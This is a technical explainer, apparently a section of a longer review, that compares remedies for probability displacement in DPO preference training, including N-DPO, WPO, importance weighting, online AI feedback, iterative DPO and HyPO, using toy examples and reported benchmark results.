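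For long responses, N-DPO replaces each probability with its geometric mean per token, in both the penalty and the DPO loss. Otherwise, small changes in each token's probability would swamp the penalty. As a result, N-DPO no longer preserves the pair's actual total probability. Suppose two 100-token responses both have a geometric mean of 0.5, which rises to 0.6 for the chosen response and falls to 0.4 for the rejected one. The penalty stays at zero, but the pair's actual total probability grows about 40 million times. The total is so small before and after that this barely affects the probability left for other responses, so preserving it would not have protected those responses much. For real text, N-DPO is better understood as a limit on how far individual token probabilities move.

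This penalty pushes the probability of every token in both responses up if the pair's total has fallen, and down if it has risen. It acts mainly on unlikely tokens, because each token's gradient is inversely proportional to its probability.

These tokens account for much of the displacement. After DPO, most tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had changed by less than 2.5 in log-probability, but the token that fell most in a response had typically dropped by about 10, making it about 22,000 times less likely. For the other two models, Im and colleagues report that 4.9% of tokens account for 68% of the net fall in Mistral-7B-Instruct, and 1.8% account for the same share in OLMo-7B-SFT.

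Full stops, line breaks and words such as "the" are among the most common of these outliers. A response can become thousands of times less likely because the model has become more likely to start a new paragraph at one point. This helps explain how DPO can improve a model's answers while the chosen responses lose probability.

In Llama, N-DPO greatly reduced the worst falls while hardly changing the rest of the distribution. In Mistral, it made the worst falls larger. The average change among outliers went from −4.1 with DPO to −6.0 with N-DPO, and the largest single fall grew from 22.6 to 40.3. The outlier explanation therefore fits one model well but not all three.

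N-DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.7% to 25.0% for Llama, from 23.7% to 25.5% for Mistral and from 9.0% to 9.9% for OLMo. On a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, Llama lost 3.3 points on average with DPO and gained 3.0 with N-DPO. Some of this improvement comes from averaging over length, which also changes the DPO loss. In a separate comparison where both versions used averaging, the penalty added between 0.7 and 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2. The penalty requires no extra pass through the model, but developers have to tune $\lambda$.

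Im and colleagues designed the penalty to limit changes in the probabilities of unseen responses, but they did not measure those probabilities. They tracked only the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses and otherwise relied on benchmark scores. An experiment like Ren and Sutherland's, with several acceptable answers per prompt scored before and after training, would directly test whether the penalty works as intended.

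## Remedies that change the training responses

A developer can weaken squeezing without changing the loss by bringing the training responses closer to what the model produces. Filtering pairs, for instance by CHES score, only selects among existing responses. The remedies below make existing responses more likely, change how much each pair counts, or have the model write new responses.

### Fine-tuning on the rejected responses first

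Ren and Sutherland weakened the squeezing effect by also fine-tuning the model on each prompt's rejected response before DPO. This doubles the fine-tuning data but requires no new responses or labels.

Fine-tuning on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO makes the later push against the rejected ones less harmful. It also raises the probability of a wider range of acceptable text, since both responses are often reasonable. Ren and Sutherland aren't concerned that the model will learn the rejected responses too well, because DPO pushes hard on any pair that the model fails to separate.

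They tested this on Qwen1.5-1.8B with 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. Two models went through two epochs of ordinary or extended fine-tuning, followed by identical DPO. The table shows how often the judges preferred the model with extended fine-tuning:

| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extended model starts slightly worse than the other, as expected after training on rejected responses, but overtakes it during DPO. The judges disagree about the size of the advantage, and the test covers only one small model.

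Weaker squeezing at the start of DPO can't fully explain the gain. In the model with one logit for each answer about apples, fine-tuning on "sunlight" in small steps moves the probabilities along a path, and pushing "sunlight" down again moves them back along the same path. When "sunlight" has returned to 4%, "honey" is back at its original 6%, and further pushes squeeze "honey" as much as they would have without the fine-tuning.

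The benefit must therefore come from something this simple model leaves out. One possible source is that fine-tuning on a rejected response also raises the probability of acceptable responses that resemble it. Another is that DPO measures its gap relative to the reference model, normally the newly fine-tuned one. If fine-tuning has raised sunlight to 24% and DPO divides its probability by ten, sunlight ends at 2.4% instead of 0.4%. DPO then reaches the same gap while pushing less on a very unlikely response.

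Fine-tuning on rejected responses can also backfire. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* reports that DPO gave much lower win rates when it started from a reference model worsened in this way. Ren and Sutherland's result may have differed because they trained on the chosen and rejected responses together.

### Reweighting a fixed set of pairs

Weighted preference optimisation (*WPO*; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same responses but changes how much each pair counts. If a developer sampled pairs from the current policy indefinitely and kept only those already labelled in the dataset, each pair would appear in proportion to the product of its two responses' probabilities. WPO instead multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight of this kind, $w(x,y_c)\,w(x,y_r)$.

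The probability of a long response is far too small to serve as a weight, so they use an average over tokens:

$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled at that position. Dividing by it gives the model's own samples weights close to one, even for prompts where the model spreads its probability over many tokens. If every token in both responses of a pair has half the average probability for its position, the pair gets a weight of 0.25. Training treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient.

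Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, compare the current policy with the reference model instead. Their weight is

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)},\; \epsilon\right)$$

Without the cap $\epsilon$, this weighting makes the average loss on pairs from the reference model equal the average loss on fresh pairs from the policy, if both can produce the same responses. The cap makes this match less exact but stops a few pairs with very large weights from dominating training.

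Suppose the reference model gives lemon juice 70%, salt water 20%, honey 6% and sunlight 4%, and that training has moved the policy to 85%, 11%, 3% and 1%. If each answer is a single token, three pairs get these weights, ignoring the cap:

| Pair | WPO, before training | WPO, now | Importance weight, before training | Importance weight, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honey over lemon juice | 0.147 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.61 |
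| Lemon juice over sunlight | 0.098 | 0.016 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Honey over sunlight | 0.008 | 0.0006 | 1 | 0.13 |

Under WPO, the pair in which honey beats sunlight gets almost no weight from the start. That limits the squeezing from pushing down sunlight, but it also weakens the only evidence in this pair that honey is a good answer. Pairs in which honey is chosen lose more weight as honey becomes less likely. Both methods multiply the weights of the two responses, so an unlikely chosen response reduces a pair's weight as much as an unlikely rejected one, even though training should make the chosen response more likely. A gate that depends only on the rejected response avoids this problem.

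Importance weights start at one for every pair because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. So they correct for changes in the policy during training, but not for pairs that other models wrote. A full correction would require the probabilities those models assigned to their own responses, which developers often don't have. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the same idea to the reward model in RLHF, retraining it with new weights as the policy changes, and has the same limitation.

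Both methods improved average quality. On AlpacaEval 2, WPO raised the length-adjusted win rate of a Mistral 7B model from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 28.2% to 33.8%. Scores on MT-Bench barely changed. Zhou and colleagues also built a mixed dataset with five responses per prompt from the fine-tuned model and one from GPT-4 Turbo, which also scored all six. Plain DPO on this dataset raised Llama's win rate to 44.2%, a much larger gain than from weighting alone, though better responses and a better judge probably contributed. Adding the weights raised the win rate by another 1.6 points for Llama and 4.1 for Mistral.

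Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to summarise Reddit posts. With $\beta = 0.01$, DPO and most of the regularised variants they tried peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse, while the importance-weighted version kept improving or stayed level. The average ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ fell during training, so fewer and fewer pairs affected the model, much as if training had stopped early. Because the ratios multiply over tokens, small changes per token have a large effect. If every token in two 100-token responses becomes 2% less likely, the pair's weight falls to 0.018. Displacement therefore reduces the influence of the pairs it affects, which stops further damage but also makes it harder for a good response to recover.

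### Writing and labelling new pairs

In online AI feedback, the current policy writes two responses at each training step, another language model judges which is better, and DPO updates the policy using that preference. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, give the judge each pair in both orders and average the scores, because the order can affect its choice.

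The trained model was PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L. Human raters preferred the summaries from online DPO in 64% of comparisons and those from offline DPO in 8%, and the rest were ties. For helpful dialogue, they preferred online DPO in 59% of comparisons and offline DPO in 20%.

These comparisons changed the judge as well as the responses, because humans had labelled the offline pairs. The results depended heavily on the judge's size, and fresh samples did not make up for a weak judge on this task. With Gemini Pro as the evaluator, online DPO won 82% of comparisons with offline DPO when PaLM 2-L was the judge, 47% with the smaller PaLM 2-S, and 36% with a judge as small as the model being trained.

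The method also needs many samples. Guo and colleagues saw the model's behaviour change after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 samples, far more than one person could label to personalise a model.

Iterative DPO runs the same loop in rounds, with a large batch of new pairs each time. In the version Kim and colleagues describe in their study of sampling quality, the model from the previous round also becomes the new reference model.

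Replacing the reference model after each round makes the effects accumulate. If each round reaches its optimum, it multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so two rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ have the same optimum as one round at $\beta = 0.05$. When 60% of judges prefer lemon juice to salt water, and salt water starts at 10%, one round reduces it to 0.2% and a second to 0.003%. Fresh responses don't prevent this decline, because it follows from the objective.

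In later work on online and semi-online DPO for mathematics problems, Lanchantin and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of the chosen responses did not fall much, and that adding a supervised term brought no benefit. But the chosen responses in online training are recent samples, so the policy tends to give them high probability anyway. Their average log-probability can stay high even if the policy stops producing good answers that it gave earlier in training.

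The same experiments also suggest a loss of variety. The entropy of the next-token predictions, a measure of how evenly they spread probability, fell sharply on the mathematics tasks in every setting except offline DPO. That exception may be an artefact, since the offline measurement used text from the starting model and could have missed a fall in the trained model's own text. Rewarding higher entropy did not reliably keep it stable. Entropy fell less on everyday requests, where a reward model supplied the scores, but online DPO on those requests lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on a model's own samples can therefore harm its answers to other kinds of prompts.

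*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has the AI judge score responses instead of choosing between them, then uses the scores as weights in supervised fine-tuning. The paper reports better results than online AI feedback, and closer agreement between the AI judge and people. Like Lan's reward scores, these scores could protect acceptable responses that would narrowly lose a comparison, but the reported results concern overall quality.

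### Fresh samples without fresh labels

Song and colleagues use new samples only for the KL penalty. At each step, their algorithm HyPO takes a batch of old pairs for the DPO loss and has the current policy write responses to prompts from the same dataset. It then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\; \mathrm{sg}\!\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

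Here sg means that training treats the log-ratio as a constant, so the second term has the same gradient as the KL divergence. If the policy gives a sampled response a higher probability than the reference model does, the penalty lowers that probability. Computing the penalty requires only the two models' probabilities for the response, so HyPO doesn't need a judge, a reward model or a critic.

They tested it on Reddit summaries with two Pythia models, using GPT-4 to judge the summaries:

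| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO | KL from reference, DPO | KL from reference, HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO produced better summaries than DPO while staying closer to the reference model, but its win rates were still below PPO's. Song and colleagues suggest that PPO's separate reward model may generalise better. In a chat evaluation, HyPO raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO.

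The penalty is good at catching bad responses that gain probability and much worse at restoring good ones that have lost it. Suppose DPO has moved the apple policy from its reference probabilities of 70%, 20%, 6% and 4% to 50% lemon juice, 9.9% salt water, 0.1% honey and 40% sunlight. If each answer has its own logit, one average step on the penalty alone, with a step size of 1, has this effect:

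| Answer | Reference | Current | Change in logit | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon juice | 70% | 50% | +0.51 | 72% |
| Salt water | 20% | 9.9% | +0.14 | 9.8% |
| Honey | 6% | 0.1% | +0.005 | 0.09% |
| Sunlight | 4% | 40% | −0.65 | 18% |

Sunlight loses more than half of its probability. Honey has fallen furthest below its reference level, but the policy samples it only once in a thousand responses, so its logit hardly moves. Its probability falls slightly because lemon juice gains so much. With enough steps the penalty would restore honey's probability, but slowly, and DPO updates continue in the meantime.

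### Costs and rare responses compared

The methods that need the least sampling can still learn from a response that the model would almost never write, if the dataset contains it:

| Method | New samples | New labels | Responses the model rarely writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended fine-tuning | None | None | Raises those in the dataset and probably similar ones |
| WPO | None | None | Gives their pairs little weight, whether they won or lost |
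| Importance sampling | None | None | Gives pairs less weight as their responses lose probability |
| Online AI feedback | Two per prompt at every step | One comparison per pair | Can reward them only after sampling them |
| Iterative DPO | A large batch per round | A large batch per round | Can reward them only after sampling them |
| HyPO | At every step | None | Can learn from them in old pairs, but restores lost ones slowly |

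Sampling also needs its own hardware. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 graphics processors for training and 8 for writing responses in most runs.

### Responses that the model never writes

A judge can reward a response only if it is sampled. Even if all 256,000 samples in Guo and colleagues' estimate answered the same prompt, an answer with a probability of one in a million would have only a 23% chance of appearing among them, and in practice the samples are spread over many prompts. On mathematics problems, Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip a prompt whenever all the sampled answers were wrong, because there was no correct answer to choose.

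Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, turn this into a theorem. Their example has two possible responses, and the reference model gives the better one very little probability. For small $\beta$, there is a substantial chance that online DPO stays well short of the best achievable objective throughout its first

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. That is about six rounds at $\beta = 0.05$ and 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. The result describes a worst case, but it shows that sampling from the current policy isn't a search for new answers.

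Xie and colleagues add an exploration term to online DPO that lowers the log-probability of responses sampled from the reference model, which encourages the policy to try others. In a preliminary experiment, their method matched other versions of online DPO while using much less preference data. However, the term lowers the probability of responses regardless of their quality, so common good answers may become less likely too. The policy still has to find a better answer among all the alternatives.

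*P$^2$-DPO* (2026), by contrast, argues that training needs on-policy data because DPO can't learn a preferred response that the reference model would never produce, as the KL divergence would become infinite. But a language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so the divergence stays finite. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 10% adds about 1.1 to the KL divergence, a penalty of only 0.11 at $\beta = 0.1$. If the model never produced the answer, samples from the model wouldn't contain it either.

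Such an answer therefore has to come from outside the model, as in Zhou and colleagues' mixed dataset, where GPT-4 Turbo supplied one response per prompt. Supervised fine-tuning can then make the answer likely enough to sample. If fine-tuning raises honey from one in a million to 1%, about one in 13 groups of eight samples will include it, and a judge can reward it directly. But if lemon juice earns the same reward, on-policy training may gradually make honey rare again, so the developer may need to keep the supplied answer in the training data.
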